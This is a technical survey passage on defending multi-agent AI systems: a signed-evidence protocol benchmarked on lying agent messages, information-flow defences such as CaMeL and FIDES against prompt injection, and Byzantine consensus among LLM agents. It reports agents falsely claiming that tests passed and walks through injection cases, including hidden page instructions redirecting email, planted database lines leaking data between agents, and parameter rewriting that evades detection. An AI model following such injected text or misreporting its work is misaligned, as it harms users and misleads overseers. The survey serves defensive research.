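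This rule guarantees that authority never grows. If every condition of the old grant follows from some condition of the new one, any request that meets all the new conditions also meets all the old ones. C can therefore make only requests that A could also make. The same holds at every later step, so no agent in the chain can request anything outside Alice's terms. PCM compares conditions one at a time, so it also refuses some harmless grants. For example, "at least 81" and "at most 81" together allow only order 81, but PCM does not accept them in place of "equal to 81".

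B checks the whole chain again in case the signer made a mistake. When Ghosh simulated a faulty signer that had signed 11 invalid grants, B's checks rejected all of them.

The $200 limit applies to each request, not to the total, so B still has to track what it has already paid. PCM also has no way to revoke a grant. Instead, the signer limits grants from a person to 24 hours. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that checks for revocation at every step of the chain. That check needs current information, whereas B can check a PCM message offline.

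Other designs narrow permissions in a similar way. In some, such as macaroons, a token format from 2014, the agent adds the restrictions itself. Macaroons rely on shared secrets, and *AIP* (2026) notes that any party able to check one could therefore forge one. PCM avoids this by using public-key signatures. A survey, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), finds that several early proposals favour narrowing permissions at each step, but describes this as a shared intuition rather than a settled consensus.

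### The benchmark

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages based on real test runs, web requests, file writes and approvals. Of these, 712 were lies of 16 kinds, including invented events, altered records, expired permissions and replayed messages. The rest were 83 ordinary honest messages, 35 true messages with unusual encodings, and 96 variants of honest messages with the evidence removed or replaced by the agent's own report.

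PCM accepted 10 lies, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. An agent that ignored the warning on unproven messages would have acted on 86 lies.

Ghosh compared this with simpler checks and with models of deployed protocols, including SCITT, a standard for recording signed statements in a transparency log.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, of 712 | Honest messages accepted, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
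| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 (100%) | 83 |
| A signed Agent Card | 712 (100%) | 83 |
| An RFC 9421 signature, with replay checks | 682 (95.8%) | 83 |
| Only the PCM signer's signature | 643 (90.3%) | 83 |
| SCITT receipts | 550 (77.2%) | 83 |
| AP2 mandates | 504 (70.8%) | 67 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | 365 (51.3%) | 67 |
| PCM | 10 (1.4%) | 69, and 12 more as unproven |

Three mechanisms combined still let through about half of the lies because none of them connects a claim to the record that would prove it. SCITT can confirm that a record is in the log, but a sender can attach a genuine record of a failed test to a claim that the test passed.

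The percentages depend heavily on which lies Ghosh included. Of the 712 lies, 450 concern tests, hosts or files, which AP2 was never meant to cover. AP2 caught most of the lies about permission. The figure for AP2 also somewhat overstates its performance, because it rejected 63 lies only because they lacked data that a real message would contain. Ghosh's best estimate is that AP2 would really accept 553 lies.

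Before the first run, Ghosh set four hypotheses, and two of them failed:

- **No lie would get through:** This failed, because PCM accepted 10.
- **PCM would prove at least 99% of honest claims with independent evidence:** This failed, because it proved 76 of 78 (97.4%).
- **No claim resting only on the agent's own report would count as proven:** This held for all 72 such claims.
- **Two separately written checking programs would always agree:** They did, on all 926 messages.

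### Evidence that was true and later undone

All 10 accepted lies cited genuine but outdated records. In five, the sender cited a passing test run after the code had changed and the tests had failed. In the other five, the agent wrote a file twice and the sender cited the first version. PCM's claims mean only that an event happened, not that nothing has happened since. Ghosh had documented this limit before running the benchmark.

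The 1.4% rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen in practice. PCM accepted all ten lies of this kind in the benchmark, so an attacker who knew about the weakness could use it every time.

B can reduce the risk by setting a maximum age for evidence. Ghosh advises applying the limit to the oldest record in the proof, since A could add a newer one. For a file, B can hash its own copy and compare the result with the claim.

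Ghosh has also designed two fixes for a later version. In the first, A would have to send every record from its session since the event, with a hash linking each record to the one before, so that A couldn't leave out a later failure. This would still miss a failure in another agent's session. In the second, the executor would run the tests on a clean copy of a particular version of the code and record which version it was, so that B could compare it with the version it was about to use.

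Even fresh evidence can become outdated between B's check and B's action. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls this a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to close the gap when agents change a database. One method blocks the write if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. The other checks, at the moment of writing, whether the conditions for a safe change still hold. Neither allowed an unsafe change in the main scripted tests, but the version check blocked 80% of the changes that were still safe, while the condition check blocked none of them. But the condition check missed all five hazards that its conditions did not cover.

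The version check was also more reliable when ordinary software recorded the version number. No decisions led to an unsafe change in that case, compared with 4.9% when the language model wrote down the number it had seen. The three models tested were small, and one caused most of the errors, but the result supports PCM's rule against relying on an agent's own report.

### Honest messages that PCM rejected

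PCM rejected two of the 83 honest messages. In both, the agent truthfully claimed only that it had reached a web server. The server had replied with a 404 error ("not found"), and the executor records any error reply as a failure. Ghosh plans to record the type of reply instead.

In the 12 honest messages marked as unproven, the sender cited a real approval but didn't ask B to check that it covered the request. PCM requires this check because an earlier version accepted Alice's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one.

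PCM was much stricter with the 35 true messages in unusual encodings. It accepted 5, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 18. It could reject a message, for example, because the sender had written 12000.0 instead of 12000. Ghosh had moved four honest web requests into this group from the main honest set, which probably raised the 97.4% figure.

### How far to trust the results

Ghosh built both the protocol and the benchmark, so the test covers only lies that Ghosh thought of. The first version of the protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh used the benchmark results to fix it, then tested it again on mostly the same messages, so the final 1.4% does not measure how PCM would handle unfamiliar lies. Ghosh wrote the hypotheses in a dated note but did not publish it beforehand.

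The comparisons with deployed protocols are weaker evidence because Ghosh added them after seeing PCM's results and modeled the protocols from their specifications instead of running their software. The general finding is still credible, since a signature can't show that the agent who signed is lying, but the exact percentages deserve less confidence.

The benchmark also assumes that the signer is honest, except in the 11 faulty grants. A single key signs messages, grants and checkpoints, so someone who stole it could forge an approval and everything needed to prove it. Witnesses would help only with the checkpoints. PCM also relies on the executors to record their actions accurately. If one ran a web request but recorded it under the name of a command-line tool, B could mistake a successful request for a successful test.

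### Which claims a log can support

A log can support claims about events in tools, such as a command finishing, a file changing or a person pressing "approve", because a program other than the agent can observe them. Other claims are harder to support:

- **Judgements:** A record can show that a reviewer approved some code, but not that the code is safe.
- **Forecasts:** No record can yet show that a customer will be satisfied with a refund.
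- **Facts outside the system:** An executor can record that A opened a delivery company's web page, but not that the parcel arrived.
- **Absences:** A can't prove that it never shared a customer's address, because it chooses which records B sees.

People can easily mistake a record of an event for proof of a judgement. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on extending software in stages. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, the code passed the researchers' hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. In a comparison of attempts at the same stages, the code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's last test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed. PCM could prove that the agent's tests had passed, but B would still know very little about whether the code worked. Ghosh therefore requires B to decide in advance which test commands it will accept.

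When A's message makes claims based on what A has read, PCM can prove that A connected to a website, but its records don't show which parts of the message came from that site.

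## Tracking the origin of data inside an agent

When an agent fetches a web page, the page's origin is certain because ordinary software requested it from a known address. The model then reads the page together with the user's request and writes new text that doesn't show which input each word depended on.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to boss@company.com. The body of the email should depend on the page, but the recipient should depend only on the user. If a hidden line on the page contains an instruction to write to a different address, the agent may follow it. A program could search the page for the recipient's address before sending, but it would miss an address that the page spelled out in words and the model put together. A match would also be weak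 evidence of tampering, since the boss's real address might appear on the page.

There are two ways to avoid this guesswork:

- **Keep the data out of the model.** Ordinary code holds the page in a variable and copies it wherever the task needs it. The model that makes decisions sees only the variable's name, so the record of origin stays exact.
- **Assume the worst.** Everything a model writes gets the lowest trust level of anything it has read. This is safe but crude, because after one web page all of the agent's later decisions count as untrusted.

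Both ideas come from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. Researchers there call data "tainted" if it derives from an untrusted source. The two best-known systems for agents, CaMeL and FIDES, combine both approaches.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. For the email, the first model would write a program like this:

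```
page = read_web_page("example.com/report")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this page", page)
send_email(to="boss@company.com", body=summary)
```

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design, which handles the task as follows:

1. The planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole program before anyone fetches the page.
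2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the page with a label that records its source. The planning model never sees the page.
3. The second line sends the page to a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. The summary inherits the page's label.
4. Before the third line, the interpreter applies a security policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, a policy is a Python function that inspects the tool call and its arguments and returns a decision with a reason. A policy could require the recipient to come from the user, as it does here. If a call breaks the policy, the interpreter can block it or ask the user to confirm, as TechSpot explains.

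The hidden line can still spoil the summary. It can't add a second email or change the address, because the planning model finished the program before the page arrived. If the program contains an "if", the page may influence which branch runs, but the planning model wrote every branch.

The fixed plan is also CaMeL's main weakness. Because the planner can't look at the data, it can't respond to surprises or carry out a request such as "do the tasks listed in this email". Most of the failed tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined failed for this reason. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) cites a result of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks.

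The protection also depends on correct labels, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies flaws in how CaMeL's interpreter assigns them. For example, a program might set a variable called "urgent" to "no" and change it to "yes" only if the page contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the variable keeps its trusted label, although its value depends on the page. CaMeL also retries failed programs with clean labels, even though the error message that shapes the next attempt may contain untrusted data.

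### FIDES and its two kinds of label

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the planner decide one step at a time. Each piece of data has two labels:

- **Integrity** is either trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds of data is untrusted.
- **Confidentiality** is the set of people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

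The planner's conversation has labels too. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For the email, the planner would fetch the page, receive a variable name, and have a quarantined model summarise the variable's contents. It would then send the summary to the boss without reading it. FIDES's policy for important actions can require the decision and recipient to be trusted but allow an untrusted body, so this email would pass.

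Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner may read the contents of a variable. The conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policies block most important actions. A less drastic option is to ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, and show the planner only the answer. An attacker may be able to choose the answer but can't fit an instruction into a "yes" or "no", so a policy can reasonably accept the answer.

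### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and prompt injections planted in the data. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last four columns show the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| System | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
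| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policies alone stopped the attacks, even in an ordinary agent. Hiding data in variables let FIDES complete about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same policies. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the lead grew to 16 points. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may lose less.

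The zeros for FIDES with policies exclude three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successful, which the researchers rejected after inspecting them. They did not count actions that the policies allowed, or attacks that changed only the wording of a text. They also marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company labelling its own data would have no list of attacks to work from.

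Test results for CaMeL vary between studies. Fan and colleagues found that it stopped every attack with all five models they tried, but completed only 11.3% to 30.9% of tasks, compared with 20.6% to 60.8% for undefended agents. With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL completed 30.9% of tasks in their tests but 48% in those reported by Wang, Li and Tian (2026) in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 37.5% of banking tasks with its policies on. Turning the policies off about doubled that figure but allowed some attacks to succeed. One likely reason for the lower completion rate with policies on is that many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, for example to pay a bill. A policy that stops the agent from taking the payee from a malicious file also stops it from taking the payee from a genuine bill.

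When an action is blocked, the agent often asks the user instead of failing the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore count how often an agent needs a person's help. They built a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies in advance and can ask the user to declare a piece of data trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This version needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES. But if the user overlooks an instruction hidden in the email, the agent will trust that instruction too.

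### Checking where each argument came from

Much of the work in 2026 aims to let agents read untrusted text while limiting what that text can affect. Fan and colleagues' system, PACT, gives each argument of a tool call one of six roles, such as target, command, credential or content. A web page may supply content but not a target, so it can fill in the body of an email but can't set the recipient.

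In Fan and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, PACT completed 46.4% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 30.9% for CaMeL, and let no attacks through. The security result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the undefended agent already resisted 24 of the 27 attacks. Their version of FIDES resisted no more attacks than the undefended agent, whereas Costa and colleagues found that FIDES with suitable policies stopped every attack, so the two teams probably did not test the same thing. Fan and colleagues also describe CaMeL and FIDES as making one decision about a whole tool call, although both can apply different rules to different arguments.

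PACT's larger problem is that its software has to work out afterwards where each argument came from. It looks for exact matches, applies some rules of thumb and uses a language model for the remaining cases. On 20 real MCP tools, it identified the origin correctly 77.4% of the time and the role 87.1% of the time. PACT made no mistakes in tests where the researchers supplied the correct origins and roles, so the rule itself seems sound, and the hard part seems to be recovering the origin once a model has read the data.

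AuthGraph, by Wang, Li and Tian, is stricter about sources. Before the agent reads any outside data, a separate model lists which tool each important argument must come from. If a user wants to book a trip, the flight number must appear in the flight search results. A fake flight number planted in a hotel listing fails this check. With GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 40% to 1% and completed 76% of tasks.

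### Rewritten parameters and legitimate reuse

Tests of *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) show that searching for copied text can produce both false positives and false negatives. AGATE is designed to determine separately who authorized an action and where its data came from. Suppose a maintenance guide contains an instruction for an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a public DNS record, and the value is really the server's password. The agent may be allowed to read the file and update the record, but it shouldn't put the password in the record.

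AGATE stores hashes of short passages that the agent reads and looks for the same passages in outgoing tool calls. In one test, an attack got past it by rewriting the parameters so the passages no longer matched. AGATE also blocked at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks, because ordinary work often involves copying text. Looser matching would catch more rewritten text but also block more harmless copying.

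Two other systems learn from examples instead of relying only on fixed rules, and neither can guarantee that an attack will fail. Agent-Sentry has the agent report where each argument came from and compares the pattern with those of earlier legitimate runs. Sequeira and colleagues found that it blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. They don't fully trust the agent's reports, since an injection could influence those too. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to compare the proposed action with an alternative, such as refusing. It follows the cautious rule described earlier, treating anything the agent writes after reading outside data as coming from outside. On a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, PROVISO beat the best earlier defence by 13.84 points at detecting malicious add-ons and 7.07 points at detecting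 unsafe tool calls.

### Results passed from one agent to another

Labels can also disappear between agents, even if each agent handles its own data correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked an orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. A line planted in the applicant database contained an instruction to send a copy to an outside email address.

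The database agent returned the records, and the orchestrator had a quarantined model summarise them. Neither agent's planner saw the planted line. But the orchestrator put the summary into its instruction to a notification agent, which treated the whole instruction as a trusted request from its user. The notification agent's planner read the line and added an email to the outsider. As in the refund example, a signature would not have helped.

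The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into two parts. One contains the instruction, which the interpreter rejects if it depends on any tool's output. The other contains data, which the receiving planner can refer to by name but can't read. For example, the orchestrator would write "send the provided content to Julie" and attach the summary as data.

Multi-CaMeL was tested on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Results varied widely between models. Without a defence, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. Every attack that got past separate CaMeL agents used the gap between agents. CaMeL's security policies were off during the tests, so the results show that attackers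 could not add actions to the plan, but not that data always went to the right place.

The drop in completed tasks was moderate for strong models. On a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and by 0.85 points for those two models. In some failures, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The planner above it had already written its program and could not see the substitution, so it continued with the wrong data.

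Multi-CaMeL relies on uncompromised software to pass the labels along. If an attacker controls one of the agents that pass them, that agent could change "untrusted" to "trusted". *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a central layer of software that prevents this. When a tool extracts hidden text from an image, the layer attaches the label and signs it with an HMAC key that no agent holds. The layer also keeps its own record of what each agent has received. It blocks an important action if untrusted data has reached the agent, even if the agent presents a valid label for some other piece of data.

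In a test with 24 malicious texts, every attack succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with signed labels. Unsigned labels worked equally well until they had to pass through a compromised agent. The system at first completed only 67% of legitimate tasks, but completed 100% after the researchers added a controlled way to declare data trusted. The test was small. The method also requires every tool call to go through the same trusted layer, so agents at different companies would have to agree on who runs that layer.

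### A correct label on a false statement

Labels limit what a text can make an agent do, but they don't show whether the text is true. In the email example, the page could contain false figures, or an instruction to the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The email would still go to the boss with a correctly labelled body, but the summary would be false or empty. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the body to be trusted too, but the agent could then no longer email summaries of web pages. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps in CaMeL's security: manipulated output, unchecked trust in the user's request, and leaks through side channels such as timing.

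A trusted source can also be wrong. AuthGraph requires flight numbers to come from the flight search, so if an attacker puts a fake flight into the search results, it passes the check. Wang, Li and Tian exclude this case from what AuthGraph is meant to prevent. An honest mistake in a company's own database would pass the check for the same reason.

### Who may say what about whom

*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, October 2026) proposes a check that catches some false statements without establishing the facts. In the paper's example, an agent has to choose between two software packages, "connreef" and "poolwarden". Poolwarden's publisher falsely claims in its own package description that connreef's development has stopped and that poolwarden is its maintained successor. The agent believes this and installs poolwarden.

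Origin labels can't catch this, because the description comes from poolwarden's publisher through the registry's normal channel. Restricting where the package name can come from doesn't help either. The user asked for a suitable package without naming one, so the agent can't do the task unless it is allowed to accept names from the registry, including poolwarden.

Louck and colleagues would instead check whether the publisher has standing, meaning that it is entitled to make claims about the subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not to announce that a competitor's has been abandoned. To apply this rule, software must know who published the description and which package each sentence is about. The registry already records the publisher, but that information is usually lost when the description reaches the model as plain text.

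In tests on 72 pairs of packages from four registries, the attack succeeded on all 72 with no defence and on 69 when the description had a valid signature. Rewriting each description as a statement by its publisher, so that the model could see who was speaking, stopped none of the attacks. The software therefore has to act on the result of the check, for example by deleting the sentence before the model reads it.

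In one configuration, the check stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. In tests on thirteen other agents, deleting the offending sentences reduced the attack's success rate from 50.7% to 10.3%. The benefit depends heavily on the model, because some of those agents almost always believed the false claim and others never did.

The check can also remove true statements. If a competitor had correctly warned users about TanStack's packages on the evening of May 11, the check would have removed the warning because the competitor had no standing to make it. The check also misses some manipulation, such as a description that persuades the agent to judge packages by a criterion that favours the attacker. Nor does it stop a publisher from lying about its own package, so an agent needs evidence from someone else to test those claims.

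## The Byzantine generals problem: agreement when some parties lie

An agent that asks several others about a claim must allow for some of them lying. A liar can also tell different agents different things, and honest agents who compare what they were told may still be unable to work out who lied. Computer scientists call a participant "Byzantine" if it may misbehave in any way. The name comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982).

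The Byzantine generals problem was about reliable computers. A missile-defence system might run the same calculation on several processors and take a majority vote. But if a faulty radar sends different readings to different processors, even the working processors will disagree.

In the story, generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants. Any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal generals need a procedure that meets two conditions, whatever the traitors do:

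- Agreement: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- Obedience: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the commander's order.

"Loyal" means only that a general follows the procedure. Among AI agents, the commander is whichever agent reports something, and the lieutenants are the agents that must act on the report. If every agent takes a turn as commander and reports its own opinion, all the loyal agents get the same list of opinions and can take a vote.

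### Three generals without signatures

Suppose there are three generals, at most one is a traitor, and nobody signs messages. The commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack. Lieutenant 2 then tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and told both lieutenants to attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying.
- The commander is the traitor and told Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 is reporting this honestly.

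Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases and so must act the same way. The obedience condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack if Lieutenant 2 is lying, so Lieutenant 1 must also attack if the commander is lying. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant must retreat whenever the commander orders it. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat, which breaks the agreement condition. Further messages don't help if the traitor lies consistently.

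A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and share the same three versions, so they make the same decision.

In general, tolerating m traitors without signatures takes at least 3m + 1 generals. To see why, suppose six generals could tolerate two traitors. Three generals could then each play the parts of two of the six and tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. The procedure for larger groups repeats the relaying, so the number of messages grows quickly. With ten generals and three traitors, the last round alone takes 3,024 messages.

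### The signed-message algorithm

With signatures, Lieutenant 2 can't invent an order from the commander. The algorithm that Lamport and colleagues give for up to m traitors works as follows:

1. The commander signs an order and sends it to every lieutenant.
2. A lieutenant who receives a correctly signed order for the first time records it. If fewer than m lieutenants have signed it, the lieutenant adds a signature and sends it to every lieutenant who has not yet signed.
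3. When no more messages can arrive, each lieutenant looks at the recorded orders. A lieutenant with one order obeys it, and a lieutenant with none retreats. A lieutenant with several applies a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as "retreat".

Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, and the commander signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2. When the lieutenants exchange orders, both see the contradiction. Only the commander could have signed the two orders, so both lieutenants know the commander is the traitor, and both retreat. Suppose instead that the commander orders both to attack and Lieutenant 2 is the traitor. Lieutenant 2 can pass on the real order or say nothing, but can't forge a different one, so Lieutenant 1 sees only "attack" and obeys it. *Consensus as Collapse Policy* (2026) notes that with signatures "equivocation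 becomes portable evidence", since a lieutenant can show the two orders to anyone.

The algorithm works for any number of traitors, as long as the generals set m at least that high. Traitors could still hold back an order and show it to a single loyal lieutenant at the last moment. This can matter only if the commander is a traitor, because a loyal commander signs just one order. If fewer than m lieutenants have signed the late order, the loyal lieutenant still passes it on to the others. If m lieutenants have signed it, at least one of them is loyal, because the commander is a traitor and that leaves at most m − 1 traitors among the lieutenants. That loyal signer has already sent the order to everyone else. All loyal lieutenants therefore record the same orders and make the same choice.

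This guarantee covers the delivery of an order. If the generals use the algorithm to share their opinions and then vote, traitors who outnumber the loyal generals will still win the vote.

### What the algorithm assumes

Agents on an open network may not meet all of the algorithm's conditions:

- Nobody can forge a loyal general's signature. An agent whose key someone has stolen counts as a traitor, even if the agent itself works correctly.
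- The generals know who is taking part and which key belongs to whom. In a Sybil attack, one party could add more traitors than the others had planned for.
- Messages between loyal generals arrive, either directly or through other loyal generals.
- A general can tell when a message isn't coming. This requires a limit on delivery times and clocks that roughly agree. Lamport and colleagues report that without such clocks or an equivalent, no solution exists even if the traitors' only offence is silence.
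- Loyal generals follow the procedure exactly. Ordinary code can do this, but a language model may not.

If the generals use the algorithm more than once, they also have to number their orders so that a traitor can't replay an old one.

### Agreement on a false statement

Suppose the tests failed, but an agent signs the statement "the tests passed" and sends it to every other agent. Each loyal agent records that one statement and acts on it, so they all agree on something false. Signatures expose a liar in this algorithm only if the liar sends conflicting statements. A loyal agent that is mistaken causes the same problem, because the obedience condition requires the others to accept what it says. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions can't correct a meaningless reading from a faulty sensor, and they recommend using several sensors.

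In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) measured agreement and accuracy separately, using GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models that sent signed A2A messages. In one task, six agents each held a fact about how many workers a site needed. Two of the facts described the same contract in different units, and another cancelled a contract. None of the agents was hostile. When they exchanged only their estimates, 38 of 240 groups agreed to within one worker, but 37 of those 38 were wrong. When they also explained their estimates, 100 of 240 groups agreed, and 92 of those were right. In another 72 groups, the median estimate was accurate although the members still disagreed.

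A majority can also approve a weak proposal when other agents have better ones. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system where this can happen because agents vote only on a leader's proposal.

The 3m + 1 bound doesn't help if all the agents share a fault. A group of ten agents can tolerate three faulty ones, but if all ten use the same model and it misreads a rule, all ten are faulty. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of agents reviewing a request to let a service account change a production system. Every agent follows the voting procedure and signs one consistent vote, and enough of them approve the request, but the change breaks a security rule.

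He and Yu propose using tests to estimate two further numbers: how many honest agents might approve the same bad request, and how many might fail to approve a good one. Suppose there are ten agents, at most one is malicious, and up to four honest ones might approve the same bad request. A bad request could then get five approvals, so the system must require at least six to be safe. But if four honest agents fail to approve a good request and the malicious one refuses, only five approvals remain and the request stalls. Adding an agent from a different company helps only if tests show that it makes such shared mistakes less likely.

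### Whether honest agents can agree

Several experiments have let language models decide for themselves how to reach agreement, instead of having code run a fixed algorithm. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) asked agents to settle on a number that one of them had held at the start. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to settle on 0 or 1. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) gave agents conflicting interests. They earned money only if they all chose the same colour, but half earned more for red and half for blue.

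The table shows how often groups without hostile agents succeeded.

| Experiment | Choice | Agents | Higher success rate | Lower success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | A number from 0 to 50 | 4, 8 or 16 | Qwen3-14B: 67.4% | Qwen3-8B: 15.8% |
| Grötschla and colleagues | 0 or 1 | 4, 8 or 16 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Llama 4 Scout: 67% |
| Jones and colleagues | Red or blue | 36 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 71% | Six older open models: 7.6% |

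Nobody was trying to prevent agreement, so these failures came from the agents' inability to converge. In Berdoz and colleagues' experiments, many groups reached the 50-round limit without agreeing, and larger groups did worse. Grötschla and colleagues' results suggest that small models are part of the reason, though their task, choosing between 0 and 1, was also easier.

Agents running a stronger model can still fail to agree. GPT-5.6 Sol never reached agreement when Jones and colleagues divided the 36 agents into nine tightly connected groups and did not let them send messages. Agents can also change their minds after most of them have agreed, so *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) proposes a protocol that waits for a majority to remain stable before making the majority's answer final.

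Suspicion can prevent agreement even when everyone is honest. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of Berdoz and colleagues' runs when the prompt did not mention hostile agents, and in 59.1% when it warned that there might be some. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reports a larger effect in a four-agent game. The agents do best if all of them cooperate, but if any agent does not, those that do earn nothing. When each agent knew it could see messages from only two of the others, all four cooperated in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents, all four cooperated in every round. The prompts in the second version also left out the number of players, which may have contributed to the difference.

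### Adding hostile agents

Berdoz and colleagues next added between one and four hostile agents to groups of eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one hostile agent sharply reduced the success rate. The hostile agents mostly kept the groups from agreeing before time ran out, and rarely got them to settle on an invalid number. The hostile agents had to send the same message to everyone and could not impersonate other agents, so signatures would not have helped.

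In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents using the small model Llama-3.2-3B. The honest agents agreed in seven of ten trials with no hostile agents, one of ten with two hostile agents, and three of ten with four. In every group, fewer than a third of the agents were hostile. The bound guarantees that a working procedure exists for such groups, but not that language models will follow one.

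Anand and Pappas then had ordinary code discard the highest and lowest proposals before the honest agents saw them. With two or four hostile agents, the code removed that many proposals from each end, and the honest agents agreed in all ten trials. The method also worked when the code assumed six hostile agents but there were none, two or four. But the hostile agents were pushing towards the extremes, which this filter removes. A subtler attacker could propose numbers within the honest agents' range.

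In El Mir and colleagues' game, one agent that always promised to cooperate and never did reduced the rate of full cooperation from 77% to 0%. The drop to 0% follows from the rules, so the other agents' response is more informative. They cooperated in 98% of their choices in the first round and 43% in the second. They had noticed the betrayal, but some kept cooperating and earned nothing.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of language-model agents can tolerate more faulty participants than the classical limit of one-third. Their system gives more weight to confident agents, and they tested it on groups of seven in which they classed six as malicious. In one test, where the agents stated their own confidence and could all communicate with one another, average accuracy on ten maths questions rose from 70% to 90%. But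 the "malicious" agents were weaker models that tended to get the chosen questions wrong, not agents trying to deceive. If all six had been lying, accuracy before voting could not have been as high as 70%. The result therefore doesn't contradict the classical limit, which covers the worst a traitor could do.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method against an agent that gave wrong answers and always claimed complete confidence. The other six agents were honest, though two used a weaker model. On 30 commonsense questions, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% when all seven agents could communicate with one another. This failure did come from a lie, because the method lets agents adopt the answer of a more confident neighbour.

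In Lee and colleagues' alternative, each agent ignores the senders' stated confidence, scores the answers itself and discards some of the worst. Average accuracy stayed at 69.5% with the same mix of agents. Because the agents score with their own language models, a wrong answer can still score well if the receiving agents share the mistake.

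## Requiring several signers or several delivery routes

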